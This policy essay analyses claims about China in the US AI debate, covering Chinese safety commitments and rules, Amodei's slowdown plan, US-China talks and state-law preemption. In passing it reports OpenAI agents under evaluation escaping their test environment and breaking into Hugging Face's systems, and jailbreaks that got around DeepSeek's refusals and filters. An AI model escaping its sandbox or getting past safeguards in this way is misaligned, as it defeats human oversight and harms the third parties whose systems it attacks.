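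Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that the company is not indifferent to safety. It announced the model in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and said it had added safeguards against malicious requests. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners four months earlier for similar reasons.

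The precaution was short-lived. Z.ai has since published the weights, according to NIST. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove its refusals entirely, as CAISI pointed out about GLM-5.2. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had welcomed "having more models" in July, but he responded to the August launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI had a safety failure of its own when agents it was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

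Publishing weights explains part of the gap between the two countries. Anthropic can put filters around Claude, watch how people use it and close accounts. A company that publishes its weights can rely only on the refusals it trained into the model. Meta also published Llama's weights, and Llama scored almost as badly as DeepSeek in Cisco's test. But DeepSeek and Moonshot chose to publish knowing that it weakens their control.

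### "Unlike all U.S. frontier AI labs"

Only Anthropic made a detailed claim about safety policies, and Clark worded it in several ways. In June 2025, he told the House committee that "unlike all U.S. frontier AI Labs", DeepSeek had not published a policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities and add suitable guardrails. In September, he repeated this but compared DeepSeek with "major" American labs. A few pages later, he wrote that, unlike *all* of them, DeepSeek "has not publicly committed to the basics of responsible model development and deployment".

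The narrower claim, about a published policy, can be checked against the dates on which developers issued their safety frameworks.

| Developer | First safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version on August 20, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None by September 2025 |

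Clark was right about DeepSeek on both occasions. He was not quite right about "all" the American labs in June, because xAI had only a draft framework, which it said would apply to future models, and had missed its own May deadline for finishing it. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. According to the date given in Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the same committee, xAI's final framework came out three weeks before Clark's written answers, so his narrower claim was accurate by then.

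The broader claim in those answers was wrong. In December 2024, DeepSeek had joined 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, in signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body close to China's industry ministry, organized the commitments. The companies promised what are surely "the basics of responsible model development": to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and fund research on the safety of advanced systems.

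Clark could fairly reply that promises don't amount to a policy. The nearest international equivalent is the commitments 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, to publish how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't. The Chinese commitments have no such thresholds and don't require a company to publish a framework or hold back a model. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline.

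The American promises were voluntary too, and three of the developers in the table had a framework when DeepSeek signed. The others that had signed in Seoul produced theirs around the deadline. So although most American companies had moved from a joint promise to a written policy in 2025 and most Chinese companies had not, this difference was recent. One exception was Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops its own models. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, that sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive people or copy themselves.

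Clark also wrote that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing it did before release, "if any". One week later, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, with a long supplement on safety. DeepSeek had run R1 through public tests of harmful content and judged the bare model's safety to be moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o. This is close to what Cisco had found. DeepSeek claimed better results for its online service, where a separate system screens what users type and what the model answers. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous instructions out of R1, and that R1's reasoning ability made such instructions more practical.

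That account of the problem is fairly candid, and it came eight months after DeepSeek released the model publicly. It includes no results on whether R1 could help someone build a biological weapon or take down a network, the tests that the American frameworks mostly focus on.

### What the Chinese government requires

China's government has regulated chatbots longer and more strictly than the US government has. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the chatbot to the Chinese public.

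A technical standard of February 2024 sets out what the assessment involves. The developer must draw up at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, plus two separate sets of at least 500 questions each. One set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. The other contains questions it should answer, to catch models that refuse everything. The questions are too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic, which expected a refusal rate of 50% on its biological questions. But the required refusal rate shows that the Chinese government is not indifferent to what models say.

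The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. It requires refusals only for the first two groups. The first includes the promotion of terrorism and violence along with subversion and separatism. No group is specifically about helping users build weapons or attack computer networks, or about models escaping human control.

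A national standards committee and China's computer emergency center published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that criminals could retrain open models for harmful purposes, and that advanced systems might escape human control. To address loss of control, it recommends that people make the final decision at critical points and be able to shut a system down. The first version, published a year earlier, had already raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

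But the framework is only advisory, and by the end of 2025 no binding Chinese rule required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, publish a safety framework, or withhold a model that failed testing. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but doesn't specify what developers must do. The Interim Measures also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. They don't apply to someone in Germany who downloads R1, for example, and CAISI tested downloaded copies.

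Xi Jinping has also addressed AI safety. Chhabra quoted his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo to show that China wants to "seize the initiative" in AI. In the same remarks, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. This part of the speech should count as evidence of what Beijing wants as much as the part Chhabra quoted.

### Does censorship count as safety?

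Anthropic's best reply is that nearly all of this enforcement concerns political content rather than safety. Clark told the committee that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks as American ones without the measures to reduce them, and that the main sign of intervention was "in making their systems conform to CCP doctrine". A model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square may still explain how to culture a pathogen, so strict political censorship is no evidence of care about preventing that kind of harm.

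This is largely right, and it is the main reason to discount claims that China leads the world in AI safety because it has the most rules. Clark's figures can also be accurate even though China has a registration system, because DeepSeek had to pass an examination on politics but was not examined on biology.

The reply does not show indifference, because DeepSeek's political controls could also be bypassed. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described how the chatbot changed the subject when users asked what had happened in Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989. When they asked about Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of the tanks, and told it to use special characters, it answered accurately. Beijing clearly cares about Tiananmen, yet a simple trick could defeat a safeguard on that subject in early 2025. Weak safeguards on other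 subjects are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek or the government didn't care about those subjects. They may show only that DeepSeek was not yet good at building safeguards.

The reply treats a lack of binding rules as proof that a government does not care about AI safety, a standard Washington would also have failed. In September 2025, no federal law required American developers to test for biological or cyber risks either, and six months earlier OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules on that subject. American labs did more than Chinese ones by choice or because they had promised to in Seoul.

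It is fairer to say that by 2025 Beijing had noticed the catastrophic risks and written about them at length, but had not yet put them ahead of growth or political control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's phrase "meaningful steps" reasonably describes what Beijing has written but somewhat overstates its enforcement. Chinese developers already submit their chatbots for approval before launch, so if Beijing's priorities change, regulators could add questions about pathogens and malicious software to the existing tests without creating a new system. Whether Beijing would do so if that meant holding back its best models is harder to say, because it depends on what the party wants from AI.

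## Does China aim to dominate AI, and would it race on if the US slowed?

In March 2025, Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and OpenAI used the claim to support most of its requests. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Amodei's claim is harder to check than Lehane's, which anyone can compare with China's published plans, because it predicts how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown that has never happened.

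### The 2030 goal

Lehane's date almost certainly comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, its AI theory, technology and applications were to reach "world-leading levels" overall, and China was to become the world's *zhuyao* center of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "primary", which would put China ahead of everyone, or "major", which would make it one of several leading centers.

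Even on the modest reading, reaching world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and applications would mean at least matching the United States. The State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition. Lehane's paraphrase is therefore fair, though a little stronger than the original, and a citation would have helped his case.

The plan is less useful as evidence of what China would do with the lead. Its numerical targets are for industry size. By 2030, core AI businesses were to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) and related businesses ten times that. The plan was also more than seven years old when Lehane wrote, and Chinese leaders have since set other goals for AI.

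| Document | Date | Relevant goal |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | World-leading levels overall by 2030 |
| Statement from a Politburo meeting | April 2023 | "Attach importance to" developing general AI, and guard against its risks |
| State Council opinions on "AI Plus" | August 2025 | Widespread use of AI devices and agents: over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |
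| Party recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan | October 2025 | Carry out AI Plus in full, and take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies |

AI Plus sets 2030 as a deadline for adoption. China could meet it with models a year behind the American ones, provided they were cheap and enough people used them. But the State Council did not withdraw the 2017 goal, and AI Plus also calls for basic research and new model designs. The party's recommendations for the five-year plan call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, so their competitive language is about using AI in places like factories and hospitals.

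Chinese plans are good evidence of what leaders want but do not reliably predict what China will achieve. A 2015 industrial strategy is widely understood to have aimed for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025, and China fell far short. None of these documents sets a goal of leaving other countries without AI, although Chhabra's phrase "run-the-table dominance" suggests that China has one. They do support the claim that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI, as the US government also does.

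### Human-level AI or AI in every factory?

Some American analysts read these documents as evidence that China is racing to AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI first. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have long argued that Chinese scientists and officials take AGI seriously and pursue it by several routes, including computing modeled on the brain. The Politburo's 2023 statement is good evidence for this view, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote "general AI" a month later. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covers both AGI in Altman's sense and ordinary general-purpose models such as chatbots, so it is hard to tell how ambitious the officials were.

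Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Sheehan read the plans as a drive to spread AI through the economy. Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 give this reading some support. Chhabra quoted them to show that Xi wanted to seize the initiative, but the state news agency headlined them with a call for self-reliance and an "orientation toward applications".

Some Chinese nationalists describe the difference similarly. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, wrote in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that American AI is a huge head on a body that has not kept up, whereas Chinese AI has developed within ordinary industry. A day earlier, he had said that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025 and that he expected more than 900 million in 2026. Hu was writing to flatter Chinese readers, but adoption on that scale shows that AI Plus is more than a slogan, though it doesn't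 rule out a push for AGI as well.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. In January 2025, China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The next month, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and it later said it would spend more. By comparison, Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single financial year. The largest Chinese figure is the state-owned Bank of China's plan to provide at least 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years, but that covers the whole AI supply chain, and much of it will be ordinary lending.

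These sums might be small only because Chinese companies can't buy the chips to spend more on. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Beijing's behavior when chips are for sale is therefore better evidence. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that believed AGI was a few years away and would be decisive would surely have let its companies buy every chip they could. Beijing seems to have preferred to give its own chipmakers customers, even if that slowed its AI developers. This fits a long campaign for industrial leadership and independence better than a rush to build AGI.

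Chinese developers' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. But Baidu's Robin Li said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Executives in any country also have a reason to exaggerate, which is to impress investors, though Liang had less reason because DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026.

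So Lehane was right that China wants to lead in AI, but there is no good evidence for the stronger claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. The state could start racing quickly, because several Chinese companies already want to build AGI and are a few months behind American companies.

### "Simply keep going"

Amodei based his January 2026 prediction on the enormous economic and military value of AI and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. He concluded, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." He still thought democracies could move somewhat more carefully if chip controls held autocracies back.

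His phrase could mean that Chinese developers would keep working until they matched the last American models, which is close to certain, since they would be foolish not to. It could also mean that they would then keep advancing as fast as the Americans would have. The United States would lose its lead by slowing down only if the second reading is true.

The newsletter essay *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. This possibility is awkward for Anthropic, because developers who depend on copying would slow down once they had nothing new to copy. But the engineers behind Kimi K3 would still know how to train models if Anthropic stopped releasing its own, so Chinese developers would probably keep advancing beyond the American frontier, though more slowly than they approach it now.

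The history of arms control gives Amodei some support. In 2020, when Washington pressed China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia, a Chinese official replied that Beijing would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Beijing did not want to discuss limits while it was far behind. A more worrying precedent is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in the world. An AI agreement would be open to the same kind of cheating, because a training run can look much like other work in a data center.

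There is also evidence that Beijing will hold back a valuable technology when it sees a threat to itself. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT's release, when the government's new approval system was in place. In 2021 regulators destroyed most of China's for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. These cases show that the party doesn't automatically put growth first, but because it acted to control speech in the first case and for social policy in the second, they do not show that it would hold back for the sake of safety in Amodei's sense.

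Amodei has since accepted a version of this point. According to *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (Jung Seung-pil, 2026), he wrote on December 7, 2026, that Beijing might slow AI on its own initiative because the technology could threaten party rule. He still opposed a halt by the United States alone but said that Anthropic should join a verifiable one that included China. He thought such a halt was unlikely but worth attempting.

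In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that Beijing's current refusal is permanent. He thinks it could shift as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei changed his mind after American models misbehaved, and something comparable could plausibly change the minds of officials in Beijing.

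A post on the AI Impacts blog puts the objection more bluntly, asking what prevents a mutual pause when several people in the race say they fear it, and whether the problem is that none of the chief executives has the phone number of China's leader. This understates the difficulty, because a phone call can't verify that either side has paused. But the post is right that people often predict China would refuse a pause that no one has offered it.

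Outside observers could see some kinds of evidence against Amodei's prediction. Chinese regulators might delay a leading model because of biological or cyber risks, or let foreign inspectors into a data center. Chinese developers might release models less often after American developers slowed their own releases. Anthropic recently postponed a training run by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days after developing a new model, which could soon provide a very small test of that last possibility. However, a six-week delay at one company is probably too short to have a noticeable effect on other developers' schedules.

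### Amodei's plan to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) presented this as a change of doctrine, since in January Amodei had thought slowing down basically impossible. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and because he was alarmed by an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Neither reason concerned China, and he trusted Beijing no more than before.

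The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way.
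3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. The next day, President Trump opposed slowing down.

Several news reports described China as the plan's "toughest dilemma". The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic促AI發展減速 稱中國是最大難題* (2026) attributed the point to Amodei. But according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), the phrase was CNBC's, and Amodei did not name China in the CBS interview clip that prompted it. He said there that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit for AI, but that the military advantage of getting ahead made this very hard and he didn't know whether it was possible.

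The phrase is still a fair description of the essay. Radio France Internationale (2026) reported the essay's passages on China at length in Chinese. Amodei wrote in the essay that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, mainly their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that those projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down more than that.

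This limit is tight. PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) that Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But Chhabra had estimated the American lead at six to nine months that summer, and Trump estimated it at about a year.

Suppose the lead is nine months and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed. The lead runs out after 18 months, with the Americans nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total delay before China drew level would still be nine months. If Chinese developers dropped to three quarters of full speed, the lead would last 36 months and the total delay would be 18 months, which is within Amodei's range.

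The time the plan can gain therefore depends on how fast China advances, and Amodei proposed measures to slow it down. He asked Washington to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centers, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also asked for a crackdown on distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights. He proposed negotiating with Beijing as well, and ranked the possible agreements by difficulty.

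| Possible agreement | Amodei's estimate of its chances | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban certain dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Good, because a bioterrorist attack would hurt everyone | Few |
| Test models for serious risks before release | A global standards body is feasible, but giving it real power would be hard | Either side might secretly use untested models, for example in its military |
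| Limit the speed at which AI improves AI | Difficult but not impossible | Both sides would have to give up some advantage |
| Slow or pause AI development in general | Worth proposing but unlikely soon | Cheating could change the global balance of power |

He wanted any agreement to be either verifiable beyond doubt or narrow enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival, and he expected China to have the same worries. Research on how to verify such agreements is at an early stage. Leicht and Singer mention a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to pace AI development, and Singer notes that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

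### Can Washington contain China and make a deal with it?

Chinese officials and state media treated the essay as a plan for containment, and one commentator called its combination of restrictions and cooperation contradictory. Some Americans also criticized it. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that he had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the opposite complaint. The two complaints can't both be right, and Leavy's overlooks the condition that America keep its lead.

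Amodei anticipated the charge, arguing that restrictions give democracies more bargaining power and so make an agreement more likely. This is sometimes true. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap its medium-range missiles after NATO had deployed its own. In each case, the pressure came with an offer to lift it. Amodei made no such offer. He described the chip controls as essential to any slowdown and wanted any global agreement to preserve the American lead, at least in the near term. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to change its behavior.

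Amodei's own precedent is also awkward. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. The talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and the 1972 agreement left it with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to America's 1,054. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. These cases suggest that a rival is more willing to accept limits when it has nearly caught up than when it is far behind.

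In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it in second place permanently, so Washington should threaten "throttling" and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Unlike the controls Amodei advocates, this threat comes with a condition China could meet. It might not work, because China can apply pressure of its own, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports.

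Pressure could also backfire. Triolo fears a Chinese move against Taiwan, and FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, raised the same concern in a March 2025 report that Bauschard cites. It also warned of attempts to disrupt American AI work. The risk rises with the size of the US lead, so the lead that is supposed to bring China to negotiate might instead persuade it to act first.

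Still, an agreement to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement may offer China the most, even though it sounds the least likely. Amodei expected this process to turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one, so a limit would protect the country in second place from being left behind for good. China would have reason to want one even if it still couldn't get American chips. Washington would then be the harder side to persuade. Amodei thought that slowing from extremely fast to merely fast would do the United States little strategic harm, but an official who believes in a decisive AI advantage would see a limit as giving up that advantage.

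Amodei's claim about bargaining power would be much stronger if he named something China could gain by cooperating, such as a gradual easing of the chip controls in exchange for inspections.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi held a summit in September, less than two weeks after the essay appeared. Washington then announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen two months later. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

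Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written accounts. The only source for the broader 2026 promise is therefore one American official's statement, and China could later deny the promise or describe it differently.

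The talks are fairly good evidence that Beijing has some interest in discussing AI risks. It agreed to talk within days of denouncing Amodei's essay, which suggests that it objected more to containment than to safety. An incident channel also resembles what Amodei recommended if formal agreements failed. He proposed sharing information about self-improving and misbehaving AI so that everyone would see why recklessness is not in their interest.

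They are much weaker evidence on whether China would slow down. Human control over military decisions limits how a country uses AI, as do the easiest agreements on Amodei's list. Neither government announced shared testing before release, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, or inspections. In September, Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, so American negotiators are unlikely to have offered a slowdown for China to accept or reject.

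## Do US state AI laws give China an advantage?

OpenAI's argument for overriding state AI laws would apply equally to a friendly rival country whose companies American courts could not reach. Because the argument does not depend on China's intentions, and much of the evidence is in statutes and bill trackers, it is easier to test than most claims about China.

### The argument and the offer

Lehane called the problem "regulatory arbitrage", a term that normally means gaining by operating where the rules are looser. His March 2025 submission makes the argument in four steps:

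1. State legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and such laws could burden developers with compliance and weaken their training data.
2. States can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
3. Chinese developers therefore gain when states regulate.
4. So federal law should override the state rules.

Lehane attached an offer to the fourth step. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department would let the government test their models and keep it informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to federal contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

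Lehane's only example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first American bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. OpenAI (2024) had opposed the bill in a letter that already linked federal regulation to keeping America's lead. No state had such a law in force when Lehane wrote, so the burden he warned about was still hypothetical.

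The second step also applies to federal law, since a binding federal law on frontier models would be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against DeepSeek. The federal government does have tools that California lacks, such as sanctions and import bans, and that is a good reason to prefer federal rules. But Lehane proposed a voluntary federal scheme, which would have had no requirements to enforce against any company. His argument supports lighter regulation in general at least as well as it supports moving regulation to Congress.

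By mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress had given none of them liability protection, so they evidently didn't need OpenAI's bargain to take part, though they might have shared more under it.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI made the argument in California that August, while legislators were debating SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) told Newsom that companies in "the communist-led People's Republic of China" were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from inconsistent rules on their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

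Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had just said it would sign. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current American state law. A company prepared to follow the European code could therefore meet much of what California was considering at little extra cost. Lehane could fairly answer that he was objecting to duplication, but avoiding duplicate paperwork is much less important than winning the Space Race.

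In its public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) raised the count to 1,000 bills and wrote of compliance burdens: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a sensible argument for exempting small companies, as California did, but it greatly weakens the claim that state laws would slow the large firms, which were the ones ahead of China.

### Who else made the argument

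Others in the industry made arguments similar to OpenAI's. In a March 2025 submission, Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models so that a single national framework could protect national security. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not.

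In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a new political committee that began with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. The committee planned to spend many millions on advertisements against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Its leaders said Bores's bill was the kind of law that would open the door for China to win. Meta, which set up its own committee for state elections, spoke more vaguely about inconsistent state rules and American technology leadership.

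The claim about Bores's bill is unsupported without an explanation of how publishing a safety plan in New York helps a developer in Hangzhou. Compliance would have to take enough money or time from American developers to make them less competitive with Chinese ones.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lehane defended the moratorium by citing the race with China and quoting Vladimir Putin on the power that the winner in AI would have. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The AI Action Plan then recommended that federal agencies limit the AI funding they give to states whose rules might make it less effective.

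*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*) and said that without one China would easily catch up. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill anyway.

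On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. OpenAI had said much the same in its March footnote about needing an act of Congress. The order could give states reasons to back away from their AI laws, but those laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down.

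*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo to Justice Department staff, quoted Trump's order on American "dominance" and on the trouble that 50 regulatory regimes cause, "particularly for start-ups". But the only state law the order singled out was Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law dealt with discrimination by software used in decisions such as mortgages and hiring. The Justice Department nonetheless invoked "the AI race" when the government joined xAI's lawsuit against it in April 2026.

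Under Colorado's law, a Denver bank would have owed its customers the same duties whether its software came from OpenAI or Alibaba, so "arbitrage" poorly describes that case. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled.

The White House made a better argument in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it said states should not regulate AI *development* because this is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. This argument concerns which level of government should decide, so it could be right even if state laws placed no burden on AI companies.

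Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and placed new duties on frontier labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan took part because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to LawAI. Brad Carson of the advocacy group ARI complained to Roll Call (2026) that the bill turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Industry groups and labor also disliked parts of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

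In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and would bar states from adding obligations for developers in those areas. In the announcement, its sponsors spoke of American leadership and one mentioned "our adversaries", but none named China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

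In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January, so Trahan's version matters. As of early December 2026 Congress had not passed any such law. The leading bill also differs greatly from OpenAI's March 2025 request, because the bill's federal duties would be compulsory. By the arbitrage argument, those duties would help China too.

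### Anthropic's different conclusion

Anthropic has warned Washington about China in stronger terms than OpenAI has, but it has supported state AI laws. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in The New York Times that he sympathized with worries about competition with China, but that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was far too blunt. He asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one.

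This is in some tension with Amodei's remark to ChinaTalk that people who warn of China jumping ahead when America passes safety laws are "absolutely correct". The two views are consistent if the laws cause almost no delay and chip controls provide the lead that heavier laws would use up. SB 53 was a light burden for Anthropic, which had already published its own safety framework in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed about SB 53 even though they agreed that China was a dangerous competitor. Their disagreement is about how much state AI laws burden American developers, so evidence about China cannot settle it.

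### What the 781 bills were

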